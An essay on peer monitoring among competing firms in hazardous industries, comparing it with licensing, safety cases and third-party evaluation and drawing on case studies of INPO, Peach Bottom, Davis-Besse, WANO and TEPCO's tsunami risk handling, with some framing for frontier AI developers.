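# Peer Monitoring Among Competing Developers of Hazardous Technologies

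## What peer monitoring is and what it is compared with

In peer monitoring, a firm's competitors inspect, test or report it, either directly or through a body they jointly fund and staff. It tends to arise in industries where one firm's accident can damage all the others. Operators of US nuclear plants have inspected one another since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. Chemical companies set up a joint safety programme after the Bhopal gas leak of 1984, and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) have begun to test each other's systems.

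Peer monitoring responds to a conflict of interest. The firm that builds a hazardous system usually knows more about it than anyone else, but it also earns money by deploying it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes this conflict as structural, since the company racing for market position also decides when its own system is too risky to release. Customers can do little to correct this. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that buyers cannot evaluate the safety of aviation software for themselves, and that complex machine-learning models will be no easier. A regulator can hire experts, but the outsiders best able to judge a system are often people who have recently built and run something similar, and they mostly work for competitors that would gain customers if the system failed.

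### Four ways to check a hazardous system

The main alternatives to peer monitoring are licensing, safety cases and third-party evaluation.

Under licensing, the law forbids a hazardous activity until a public authority approves it, so a reactor, for example, stays off while the authority is slow or undecided. Under peer monitoring, the default is for a firm to carry on unless somebody gives it a reason to stop.

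A safety case is a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and describes it as a document that the operator maintains from the start of development until decommissioning. The operator has to make the argument, rather than wait for an inspector to find a flaw in the design. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes a definition in which the developer identifies the hazards, models how they could unfold and evaluates its precautions, while the regulator sets the maximum risk. A safety case works as a form of licensing where a regulator must accept it before operation begins, but a company can also write one purely for its own board.

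Third-party evaluation is the work of an examiner that is neither a competitor of the examined firm nor a public authority. (An embedded evaluator is a third-party evaluator with continuing access inside the company, close to that of an employee.)

| Regime | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | Who can stop a deployment | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer monitoring | The inspected firm and its visiting competitors | Competitors, or the staff of their joint body | Usually only the firm itself, under pressure from its peers, an insurer or a regulator | The member firms |
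| Licensing | The applicant | A public authority | The authority | The applicant for its evidence; taxpayers or fee-payers for the authority |
| Safety case | The operator | A regulator where the law requires one; otherwise the operator's management | The regulator, if the law gives it that power | Mostly the operator |
| Third-party evaluation | The firm and the evaluator | The evaluator | Usually only the firm, unless a law or contract makes deployment depend on the verdict | Often the examined firm |

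The entries about stopping a deployment are the weakest. An industry can fund a self-regulatory organisation to set and enforce rules for its members, but *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) notes that antitrust law often forbids such a body from controlling and punishing them. Pressure then has to come from elsewhere, such as the need for insurance. Jack Devanney, who writes a pro-nuclear blog, says that American nuclear plants fund their joint inspectorate and that membership is in theory voluntary, but that a plant outside it would find insurance nearly impossible to get.

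Payment matters most for third-party evaluators. An evaluator who depends on the company being evaluated for the next contract has a reason to be lenient, and Brundage and colleagues want the industry to "urgently" explore other ways of paying them. They add that AI developers typically grant access through one-off contracts and can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether it is made public.

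### Why a competitor would look, and why it might keep quiet

A competitor's main reason to inspect is shared loss, the harm that one firm's accident does to others in the industry through regulation, insurance or public reaction. Outsiders can rarely tell a careful firm from a careless one, so they punish both. In Barnett and King's example, the US government charged all chemical producers a fee to clean up toxic waste dumps because it could not establish which firms had filled them. After Bhopal, insurers grew wary of anything to do with chemicals, including operations that posed no hazard to the public.

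Barnett and King also measured the effect by following the share prices of 735 firms with chemical operations through 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000. They excluded Bhopal itself and any accident in which nobody was hurt. For each accident, they calculated how far every other firm's share price differed from its expected value five days later. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered the share prices of firms in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The average loss was about 1.1% between Bhopal and the end of the decade, when the industry started its joint programme, Responsible Care. After that, the loss was negligible.

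For comparison, an average accident cost the firm that had it about 1.4% over the whole period. The two estimates come from different models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that in the years after Bhopal a competitor lost nearly as much, in proportion, as the firm that had the accident. Barnett and King think firms organised partly because they feared a much larger accident, and don't claim that losses of this size drove them to it.

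The prospect of a shared loss may not be enough to make competitors monitor one another. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, describes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) a 1975 change to US law that obliged nuclear operators to cover one another's excess losses after a major accident. The operators founded their joint inspectorate only after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

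If bad news about one firm hurts every firm, each has a reason to find the fault but also a reason to keep the public from hearing of it. Trout recounts that when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the plant's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to emerge, and other plant owners pressed the two to settle out of court. A peer inspector who finds something alarming is in a similar position. Telling the inspected firm does little harm to the inspector's own employer, but telling the public may cost that employer money.

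Competing for customers gives a firm under inspection a reason to hide its faults from its rivals. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists reasons an AI developer might withhold information: competitors could exploit commercially sensitive details, a frank account of an incident could damage its reputation, and disclosure could expose it to lawsuits. Developers might also misreport, by accident or on purpose. The inspecting firm may be tempted to copy what it sees, or to exaggerate what it finds because a scare about a competitor's product could increase its own sales. The incentive to exaggerate does harm even when the inspector is honest, because a regulator who knows about it will discount true warnings from rivals as well as false ones.

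To deal with the copying, Kolt and colleagues would have developers give details of how they train their models only to government, and give competitors test results, incident reports and descriptions of safeguards. That seems sensible as far as it goes, though they concede that the two categories of information overlap. A new technique for making a model behave well, for example, is both a safety measure and a commercial asset.

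A firm can also free ride, benefiting from the industry's good name without paying for inspection. In the chemical industry, Barnett and King found that the launch of Responsible Care reduced the damage that a member's accident did to the rest of the industry, but that members enjoyed no more of this protection than non-members. A firm could therefore stay out, save the money and receive the same benefit. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes the general limitation: voluntary governance creates a floor "that binds only the signatories". Brundage and colleagues worry that responsible developers who pay for scrutiny fall behind those who don't, while the public remains exposed to the industry's weakest members. Kolt and colleagues propose a rule of reciprocity, under which only developers who contribute safety information receive any. This would deny free riders the information, but they would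 still benefit from the industry's reputation.

Askell and colleagues treat shared loss as one of five conditions that make cooperation on safety more likely. The others are trust between developers, large shared gains from cooperating, small losses for a firm that cooperates when the others don't, and small gains for a firm that fails to cooperate when the others do. Frontier AI may well meet the shared-loss condition but not several of the others. If being first to market is worth a great deal, a firm gains a lot by cutting corners on safety and loses a lot if it is the only one that doesn't.

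Firms can release a dangerous system even when none of them is greedy. Trout points to the "unilateralist's curse," in which several well-meaning firms each judge independently whether a system is safe to release, and the most optimistic one decides for everybody. Suppose, for illustration, that five firms could each release the same dangerous system and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Peer monitoring would help here just by letting the optimistic firm hear what the other four think.

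### The five steps of detection

Having a motive to look is a long way from preventing an accident. Call a deployment risky if a firm releases a system, or uses it internally, when the danger exceeds what the firm has shown to be acceptable. To stop one, a monitor must have access to the system, look at the part that matters, recognise the danger, report it, and bring about a response in time. If any of these fails, the deployment goes ahead. The chance of success is therefore a product of conditional probabilities:

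P(stopped) = P(access) × P(look, given access) × P(recognise, given a look) × P(report, given recognition) × P(timely response, given a report)

Take a monitor that does moderately well throughout. The figures are illustrative and describe no actual industry:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.084

This monitor stops about one risky deployment in twelve. The result is easy to miss because no single figure in the chain looks alarming. On a good day, inspectors have access to most sites, usually understand what they see, and usually report it.

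Perfecting a single step helps less than one might hope:

| Step raised to 1 | Chance of stopping a risky deployment | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 1 in 12 |
| Access | 0.105 | 1 in 10 |
| Look | 0.168 | 1 in 6 |
| Recognise | 0.140 | 1 in 7 |
| Report | 0.120 | 1 in 8 |
| Timely response | 0.168 | 1 in 6 |

Improving the weakest steps helps most, but even a monitor that always looks misses five out of six risky deployments. A monitor that performed equally well at every step would need about a 0.87 probability of success at each to stop half of them, and about 0.98 to stop nine in ten.

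In practice, improving one step can change the others, which the arithmetic leaves out. Kolt and colleagues mention that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, so raising the figure for reporting could lower the figure for looking. Access is also probably lower than it appears. In a voluntary scheme, the firm with the most to hide has the strongest reason to refuse access, so the access figure will be lower for risky deployments than for deployments in general.

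Licensing can make steps in the same chain more reliable. A licensing authority doesn't have to persuade anyone to respond, because deployment can't go ahead without its approval, and it can refuse an applicant who withholds information. If these powers made every step certain except recognition, and the authority's experts were only as good at recognition as the peers in the example, licensing would stop 60% of risky deployments instead of 8.4%. Real authorities are less reliable than this because applicants leave things out and overworked staff skim applications, and their experts may recognise less than a competitor's engineers would. But an authority could be considerably worse than peers at recognition and still stop more risky deployments.

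The product leaves out deterrence and false alarms. A firm that expects a visit may fix the problem beforehand, leaving no risky deployment to count. False alarms are safe systems that a monitor delays or blocks. An authority that can block a system by not acting is likely to produce more of them than a group of visiting engineers.

### Why success is hard to measure

Real figures would be better than the illustrative ones, but they are hard to obtain, first because severe accidents are rare. If an industry would have one every twenty years on average, at random, and peer monitoring halves that rate, the chance of twenty accident-free years is about 37% without monitoring and 61% with it. Observing twenty such years should therefore raise the odds that the monitoring works by a factor of only about 1.65.

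Inspection reports would be more informative, since inspectors find many more faults than accidents reveal, but outsiders seldom see the reports. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) describes the American nuclear operators' reviews of one another as "highly critical, yet private". The privacy probably makes the criticism franker, but it also prevents researchers from comparing what the inspectors noticed with what later went wrong.

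Most hazardous industries also have several kinds of oversight at once. American nuclear operators answer to their peers, their insurers and a federal regulator that can revoke a licence, a power Trout regards as an important recourse when peer pressure fails to move a delinquent firm. Dividing the credit for safety or the blame for failures among them is largely guesswork. When the Three Mile Island accident happened, an insurer was already covering the operators' liability to third parties and making some effort to monitor them. Trout thinks it is hard to say how many such accidents there would have been without the insurer.

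Researchers can also easily measure the wrong thing. Barnett and King measured shared loss, which can shrink because plants have become safer or because the public has become calmer. Earlier studies they cite found that members of Responsible Care cut their pollution no faster than non-members, although the industry still benefited from the programme. They also warn against inferring what an institution does from the problem it might exist to solve, when the proper test is to observe conditions before and after its creation. A 2000 review of the management literature found only one study that had done this, about hotel owners protecting the scenery at Niagara Falls.

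## How US nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and part of its core melted. President Carter appointed a commission to investigate, led by the mathematician John Kemeny. US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December in response to the commission's recommendations. They hired Eugene Wilkinson, a retired vice admiral who had been the first commander of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*, to run it.

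The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, already inspected the same plants. Its inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's teams judge it against "standards of excellence" that often go further. INPO describes this division in a chapter it wrote for the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Since this is INPO's account of itself, it is more reliable on how the visits work than on how effective they are.

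INPO is a non-profit company with 22 members. Every firm with a licence to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has belonged to it continuously. The members' chief executives sit on its board, and a council of 10 to 15 people from outside the industry advises them.

INPO's budget is about $110 million a year, or about $1.2 million for each of the country's 95 large reactors. Most of it comes from dues, which the board sets according to how many sites and reactors each member has. INPO's Jeff Place estimates that recovering from even a very simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million (Camacho 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*). If that figure is right, INPO would cover its cost by preventing one such shutdown per reactor every eight or nine years, before counting any benefit to safety.

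INPO has about 305 permanent staff. Employees on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months bring the total to about 375 and make up about a third of the technical staff. INPO also expected to borrow some 650 people for short assignments in 2025. An engineer may therefore inspect a competitor's plant a month before inspectors visit their own.

### One plant evaluation, step by step

A plant receives a visiting team about every two years. Full peer reviews alternate with a smaller check that INPO calls a continuum site visit. (The full reviews follow the programme of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the industry's international body.)

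Before the team arrives, INPO staff look for signs of decline in the operating data that plants send every month. Observers may also go ahead of the main team to watch the plant when it is busiest, for example during a refuelling outage.

A full review has usually involved 18 to 25 experts, including peers from other companies' plants. The smaller visit can start with four people: the INPO official who follows the plant all year, a specialist in how organisations work, an INPO representative for the closing meeting and one industry peer. INPO sends more people to plants that are doing worse. When a single technical problem needs attention, a separate team typically spends a week preparing and a week on site.

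The reviewers cover operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection, training, and fire and emergency preparedness. Much of their work is observation. They watch control-room crews handle simulated emergencies and, when the timing allows, reactor start-ups, shutdowns and drills. They also assess matters that span departments, such as whether the plant learns from breakdowns elsewhere and how seriously its managers take safety.

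INPO then gives the plant an overall score from 1 to 5 and presents the results to the company's chief executive at an exit meeting. The team often adds subjective comments, which INPO calls "often intuitive", so that the company can deal with a problem before it affects performance. An experienced operator on the team who feels uneasy about a control room can just tell the chief executive, whereas a government inspector from the NRC generally needs to find a breach of a rule.

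INPO treats the details of each plant's evaluation as confidential but circulates general lessons to the whole industry. Members must not pass its reports to outsiders or use them to gain a competitive advantage, and INPO expects them to keep its documents out of lawsuits. A chief executive whose plant is in trouble can't always hide this from competitors, though, because INPO's board, which consists largely of other companies' chief executives, may call the company in to explain itself.

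After the visit, INPO checks that the company has made the corrections it promised. Since 2014 it has also monitored plants between visits. Each official follows about six plants, and each plant's managers receive a summary of its performance twice a quarter. The weakest plants go into a category called full monitoring, which involves a recovery plan and help from the rest of the industry.

Plants also have to report their own mishaps, the most urgent within six business days. If INPO decides that an event matters to other plants too, it can issue recommendations that all members must act on, and the next team to visit each plant checks whether it has.

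### Pressure from peers, the insurer and the regulator

INPO can't shut down a reactor. If a company ignores its findings, INPO's chief executive approaches the company's chief executive and then, if necessary, the company's board. The last step is to suspend the company's membership.

Suspension would matter mainly because of insurance. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site, to pay for stabilising and decontaminating it after an accident. Operators buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by its policyholders. The operators have instructed INPO to give NEIL their evaluation reports, and the results affect their premiums. Devanney's claim that a plant outside INPO would struggle to find insurance makes sense, since NEIL would lose its best source of information about the plant.

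Trout points out that insurance weakens the owner's reason to take care, because somebody else will pay for part of the damage (economists call this moral hazard). An insurer reduces accidents only if its monitoring and pricing more than make up for this. NEIL has an advantage because INPO has already done much of the monitoring.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) backs up the oversight of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry's own inspection body. When INPO learns of something that a company must report by law, it alerts the company first. If the matter breaches federal rules and the company still doesn't report it, INPO has committed to making sure the NRC finds out. The two bodies are more closely linked on training, where the NRC accepts programmes accredited by an independent board within the INPO system. If the board withdraws accreditation, the company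 must report why, and the NRC inspects immediately if the cause is a breakdown in training or a significant safety issue.

### Every operator pays for one operator's accident

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which Congress last renewed in 2024, gives operators another reason to care about each other's plants. It arranges compensation for members of the public who suffer injury or property damage in a nuclear accident. They can claim against the operator without proving that it was at fault.

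The money comes in two layers. Each large reactor must carry the maximum private liability insurance available, currently $500 million. If the claims exceed this, the owners of all the large reactors in the country pay into a common pool. For a single accident they can owe about $158 million per reactor, plus a 5% surcharge of about $7.9 million if that isn't enough. With 95 reactors in the scheme, the total available is:

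$500 million + 95 × ($158.026 million + $7.901 million) ≈ $16.26 billion

A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for an accident at another company's plant. Running its own reactors well wouldn't reduce the bill, so the only way to avoid paying is to make sure no operator has such an accident.

Yet the 1975 law behind these pooled payments did not lead operators to inspect one another before Three Mile Island. One reason may be that the payments apply only after a very severe accident. The NRC reports that insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs after Three Mile Island, a seventh of what one plant's own liability insurance now covers. They have paid about $507 million for all incidents since 1957. A repeat of Three Mile Island would probably cost other operators nothing through the pool, although it could do them great harm through tighter regulation,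 public hostility and claims on NEIL.

### Peach Bottom: the warning that went to the chairman

INPO's confidentiality makes it hard to see what happens when a plant does badly. The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is an exception because some of the correspondence became public.

In December 1985, INPO counted 431 shortfalls there, 141 of them in staff performance, according to Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group. Some operators were reading unauthorised material. The next month, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to the company's chairman that standards were "unacceptably low" and that poor radiation controls might contaminate areas beyond the site. He added that the staff would not improve until the chairman himself acted.

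The NRC was also dissatisfied. In June 1986 it imposed a $200,000 penalty after licensed operators made numerous errors, and criticised the operations staff's "generally complacent attitude". The NRC's executive director made the same point in a letter to the chairman.

Neither letter solved the problem. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the company to shut down both reactors. The agency had first investigated and confirmed information about the plant, Stello (1988) told the commissioners in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*. According to the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), the agency no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would operate the plant safely. The NRC's chairman, Lando Zech, later said that there had been "pervasive inattentiveness" among licensed operators in the control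 room and that managers had failed to correct it.

Pate wrote to the company again on 11 January 1988. Its president, John Austin, forwarded the letter to the NRC with a note saying that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin 1988). He resigned five days later. Three Mile Island Alert (2019) links his resignation to INPO's criticism, including its judgement that Peach Bottom was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation".

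Four of the five steps of detection worked. INPO had access to the plant, looked at how people worked, recognised that something was badly wrong and reported it to the person at the top. Its findings may not have included the behaviour of licensed operators in the control room, but they were serious enough to act on. The fifth step, a timely response, failed, and the company ran the reactors for another fourteen months.

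INPO eventually got through to the owner's management, but by then the plant had been shut for more than nine months and the company had to satisfy the NRC before it could restart. It is hard to know what Pate's second letter would have achieved if the reactors had still been running and earning money. His first letter and the NRC's fine had both achieved little. The shutdown order changed the company's position, and no peer could have issued it.

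### Davis-Besse: the corrosion that nobody recognised

In early 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio shut down for refuelling and an inspection of the reactor vessel's head, the steel lid through which the control rods pass. Cracked tubes had let cooling water leak onto the lid. Boric acid, which is added to the water to help control the reactor, had eaten through the lid's carbon steel. Nuclear Engineering International reported that 165 mm of this steel had gone, leaving only a stainless steel lining 6.35 mm thick to hold back the reactor's pressurised water at that spot.

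The leaking water left visible deposits of boric acid as it evaporated, and the plant had a programme for finding and cleaning such deposits. An NRC inspection team concluded that the owner had not carried out the programme effectively and that maintenance workers had missed signs of the leak several times. Nuclear Engineering International quotes the agency's preliminary finding that evidence of corrosion was present by 1998 at the latest.

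According to the NRC, the owner's own investigation found that the corrosion began as early as 1996. Consultants whom the owner later hired for an arbitration case with its insurer, NEIL, argued instead that the metal disappeared rapidly and unforeseeably around October or November 2001. Their version deserves some suspicion because they were working for one side of the dispute. The timing matters for judging INPO. If the damage took five years, a plant on today's schedule would have received two or three visiting teams. If it took a few weeks, the teams could have noticed the leaks and the deposits but not the hole.

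Workers at the plant found the deposits but did not recognise what they meant. INPO's evaluations are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether its teams never looked closely at the lid, or looked and saw nothing alarming. An NRC task force found that the plant, the nuclear industry and the NRC itself had all failed to review relevant operating experience adequately. In 2003, INPO started a special programme of visits to check for this kind of leak and corrosion, which suggests that its ordinary evaluations had not examined the problem closely enough.

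One would expect this weakness in peer monitoring. Visiting engineers know what usually goes wrong at plants like their own, which helps them spot a badly run control room. But when the whole industry underestimates a hazard, the visitors are likely to underestimate it too, and adding more engineers from the industry to the team won't help much. Similarly, INPO began its special visits for steam generators in 1996, after leaks and ruptures throughout the 1980s.

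The NRC failed in a different way, by not using its power to stop a plant. Its staff suspected that tubes at Davis-Besse had cracked and were leaking, and prepared an order to shut the plant down. The owner replied that it could run safely until its scheduled outage at the end of March 2002. The agency shelved the order and let the reactor run until 16 February, according to NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. The staff hadn't predicted a hole in the lid, but they had recognised enough to want the reactor off.

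### Fewer shutdowns, but who deserves the credit?

On most of INPO's measures, American plants run very well. At the end of 2024, the median plant was available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output. Radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates were near record lows, and far fewer plants than before received low scores.

The trend in unplanned shutdowns is less smooth. After two years of record lows, the number of scrams (emergency reactor shutdowns) rose in late 2023 and early 2024. INPO traced the increase mainly to equipment such as feedwater systems, turbine generators and main transformers. Any large steam power station has such equipment, so the number of scrams partly measures ordinary industrial reliability.

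The industry also aims to halve the number of more serious events, those it classes as consequential, from the 2021 level, and INPO concedes that this is "proving to be challenging". INPO cites earlier successes in reversing a rise in engineering events around 2014 and in operating errors around 2016, each time after issuing mandatory recommendations. The recommendations may well have helped, but when an organisation steps in because a number is unusually high, the number will often fall anyway.

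Camacho mentions one attempt to isolate INPO's contribution. In a 1998 study, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effect on the nuclear fleet and concluded that it had led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output.

Such a result is hard to confirm because every American operator belongs to INPO, leaving no similar plants outside it to compare. Other things also changed in the same period. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began paying much more attention to training and human error. Operators gained decades of experience with the same machines. Deregulation exposed some plants to competition, so an idle reactor meant lost sales for its owner rather than higher bills for its customers. A simple scram costs $10 million, so a company has good reason to avoid one whether or not INPO exists.

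Output is also an imperfect measure of safety. Every day Davis-Besse kept running counted in its favour, even while its reactor lid was corroding.

Limits on working hours allow a rough comparison between voluntary effort and an enforceable rule. In 1999, twenty years after INPO's creation, plants had such limits but could waive them. About a quarter of the sites that supplied figures to the NRC waived them more than 2,000 times during outages that year, so INPO's visits had not stopped the practice. The NRC then wrote enforceable limits into its regulations, and in 2010, the first full year, sites averaged 38 waivers each. The two systems may not have counted waivers in quite the same way, but the difference is very large.

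### The argument over secrecy

Joseph Rees made the best-known case for INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the loss that all operators share when one of them has an accident. Rees describes an extraordinary transformation in the safety and management of American plants after Three Mile Island, and treats it as a surprising success for self-regulation. He calls the system "communitarian", meaning that companies hold one another to common standards as members of a community.

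Rees wrote after Peach Bottom but before Davis-Besse. Peach Bottom fits his account reasonably well, since INPO's president told a powerful company things it very much did not want to hear. Davis-Besse fits less well, because a community can be sincere about its standards and still share a blind spot.

INPO regards confidentiality as essential to its work. Plant workers speak frankly to visitors because they trust the visitors to use the information privately and constructively. INPO thinks that if outsiders misused the information, candid answers would be harder to get.

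The public therefore has to take INPO's effectiveness largely on trust. The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. The letters about Peach Bottom attracted attention because the plant had got into serious trouble. Outsiders would not know if INPO had privately persuaded ten other companies to fix similar problems, or if it had failed to persuade ten companies that then avoided trouble by luck.

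The secrecy matters more because the NRC doesn't duplicate INPO's work. NRC staff may observe some INPO evaluations if the plant agrees, and they receive part of the operating data. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". He has also defended plans to reduce NRC inspections on the ground that the industry's own safety culture is strong. Fewer NRC inspections would make the public more dependent on INPO evaluations that it can't read.

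Critics worried about the NRC's reliance on the industry long before these plans. POGO, a group that investigates the federal government, once counted 389 high-priority safety improvements that operators claimed to have made but the NRC had not verified. That complaint is about the regulator, and private peer reviews can't resolve it, however rigorous they are.

### The start-ups that have not joined

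INPO may not continue to cover the whole industry. A US Department of Energy pilot programme for new reactor designs aimed to have reactors running by 4 July 2026. When Camacho reported on it in April, nine companies were taking part and only one, Natura Resources, belonged to INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. The supplier programme is not full membership, and most would-be developers are years from generating electricity. But several start-ups plan to own and run their reactors as well as design them, which would put them in the position of the utilities that founded INPO.

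The other eight gave varied answers when Camacho's outlet asked whether they would join:

| Company | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Oklo | Hoped to join the supplier programme as early as 2026 |
| Aalo Atomics, Deep Fission, Last Energy | Possible, but no commitment |
| Radiant Industries, Terrestrial Energy | Replied without saying whether they would join |
| Antares Nuclear, Valar Atomics | No reply |

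Aalo gave the fullest explanation. Its adviser Jimmy Glotfelty said that applying INPO's model to smaller reactors raises questions, and that it was too early to commit because the company didn't yet know how the NRC would oversee commercial microreactors. In the meantime, he said, Aalo would use the best practices of INPO and others. Scott Morris, a consultant and former NRC official, said newcomers are trying to make money and haven't seen INPO make plants more reliable, so they are inclined to see it as more red tape.

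Both explanations are believable. INPO developed around large conventional reactors, and dues that depend on the number of sites and units could be expensive for a company with many small ones. The Price-Anderson pool also applies only to reactors of at least 100 megawatts, so the owner of a single microreactor wouldn't have to pay for another company's accident. But an accident at a start-up's reactor could still turn the public against large plants, and vice versa. A start-up that follows INPO's published advice without accepting its inspectors is close to being a free rider.

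Jeff Place, INPO's executive vice president for industry strategy, replied along these lines, warning of "the risk to the entire industry" if its companies fail to cooperate. He also argued that cooperation lowers costs, and said INPO had already helped bring a next-generation reactor into service in China. Eleven reactor vendors belonged to the supplier programme, another seven companies had signed confidentiality agreements and five more were in early talks. INPO has invited newcomers to join an advisory committee, where they can influence how INPO adapts to them.

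INPO may not have to rely on persuasion alone, because insurers consult its standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and at what price. But a start-up that has only a design doesn't yet need that insurance.

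## International peer reviews and the Fukushima accident

The Chernobyl accident of 1986 led the world's nuclear operators to form a joint body, as Three Mile Island had led American operators to do. In May 1989 they founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), a non-profit with an office in London and regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Every company that runs a commercial nuclear plant belongs to it. George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, said in his 2012 talk *Post-Fukushima WANO* that the founders had realised an event at one plant would affect every plant. The accident at Fukushima Daiichi in March 2011 provided fresh evidence of this. Seventeen months later, 48 Japanese reactors stood idle, most of them at plants owned by other companies.

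WANO's members are competitors only in a loose sense. A Taiwanese engineer who inspects a Japanese plant works for a company that doesn't compete with it for customers, so she has little reason to copy what she sees or exaggerate the plant's faults. WANO's members still share the losses from a bad accident.

### Reviews before 2011

WANO sends a team of engineers from other members' plants to spend a couple of weeks at a station. Taipower, Taiwan's electricity company, recorded a visit to one of its plants from 6 to 20 December 2007. Under a plan that WANO's board adopted in 2002, each plant was to have a peer review at least every six years and some kind of outside evaluation every three. A review by a national body such as INPO could count as the outside evaluation, as could a company's self-review if outsiders took part. INPO, by comparison, visits American plants about every two years.

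Every station had received at least one review by August 2011, but Felgate (2011), in an earlier talk with the same title, counted 21 that did not meet even the six-year goal, some with gaps of 10 to 13 years. Reviewers kept finding the same weaknesses on return visits. WANO also wanted at least one mishap report a year from each reactor, but received none from about 30 of them.

WANO could do little about this. INPO can rely on a single insurer and a single national regulator, whereas WANO's members answer to different insurers and regulators in dozens of countries. WANO also had no scores like INPO's, and planned a grading system only after Fukushima. Felgate expected the accident to bring "greater member accountability to member obligations", which suggests that members had faced little accountability before.

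### What TEPCO knew about tsunamis

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, made its fullest admission of fault in its *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013), written after critics dismissed an earlier report as self-justification. TEPCO had an incentive to play down what it knew, so the dates and figures it admits to are probably sound. Its explanations for the delays deserve more caution.

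When TEPCO applied to build the plant in 1966, it assumed a maximum tsunami of 3.1 metres, the height of the 1960 tsunami from Chile, which was the highest on record there. In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a method for calculating tsunami heights. TEPCO used it to raise its estimate to 5.4 to 5.7 metres, then raised pumps and made buildings watertight. The method usually gave about twice the highest recorded wave, so TEPCO thought it cautious. But the method assumed that no large tsunami would start off Fukushima, because none was on record.

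Five months later, a Japanese government body for earthquake research disagreed. It concluded that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including the stretch off Fukushima. TEPCO concedes it was easy to see that this would raise the design height. The company left the question to the civil engineers, who were starting work on a new method.

In December 2004, the Sumatra tsunami flooded the seawater pumps of a nuclear plant at Madras in India. In 2006, Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), held a study group on flooding, which TEPCO attended as an observer. A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters then worked out how increasingly high waves would affect one of Fukushima Daiichi's reactors, and how to protect it. Some of the trainee's ideas still looked useful after the accident, but nobody at TEPCO had seriously evaluated them.

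Between March and July 2008, TEPCO finally calculated that the earthquake the research body had warned about could cause a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO estimated that a sea wall would cost several tens of billions of yen and debated whether the calculation was reliable. In June 2009 it asked the civil engineers to review the calculation, and in August 2010 it set up a working group on countermeasures.

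The tsunami that hit the plant on 11 March 2011 was 14 to 15 metres high, and the ground beneath Units 1 to 4 was only 10 metres above the sea, according to INPO's *Lessons Learned from the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power* (2012). The water flooded the emergency generators and switchgear, the reactors lost cooling, and the fuel in three of them was soon badly damaged. TEPCO now thinks waterproof battery rooms or back-up power sources might have prevented the worst of the release, even without a seawall.

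The government's inquiry found in its December 2011 interim report that people had underestimated tsunami risks for years, according to FRONTLINE's *Yotaro Hatamura*, an interview with the inquiry's chairman.

TEPCO also had a history of hiding problems. In August 2002 it disclosed that staff had covered up faults. It had started investigating after General Electric, which had supplied the first reactor, reported two matters, and it found that it had improperly handled 16 of the 29 items it examined in its inspection records. Two months later it admitted misconduct in leak tests on the containment vessel of Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 1. This misconduct was worse because the tests were part of a government inspection. NISA shut the unit for a year, and TEPCO's president and five executives resigned. In 2006 TEPCO announced that it had falsified seawater temperatures at another plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

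### Twelve reviews and no flood warning

Outsiders reviewed TEPCO a dozen times before the accident, not counting follow-up visits. The reviewers came from WANO, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, a United Nations body) and the Japan Nuclear Technology Institute (JANTI, an industry body).

| Site | WANO | IAEA | JANTI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fukushima Daiichi | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Fukushima Daini | 1 | 1 | 2 |
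| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Head office | 1 | – | – |

TEPCO lists these reviews without dates, so it isn't clear whether any team visited Fukushima Daiichi after the 15.7-metre calculation. TEPCO reports that the reviewers' findings mainly concerned operations, maintenance and radiation control. Staff seem to have treated the visits as a burden. Follow-up inspections interfered with their normal work, so they concentrated on avoiding findings and on dealing neatly with any they received.

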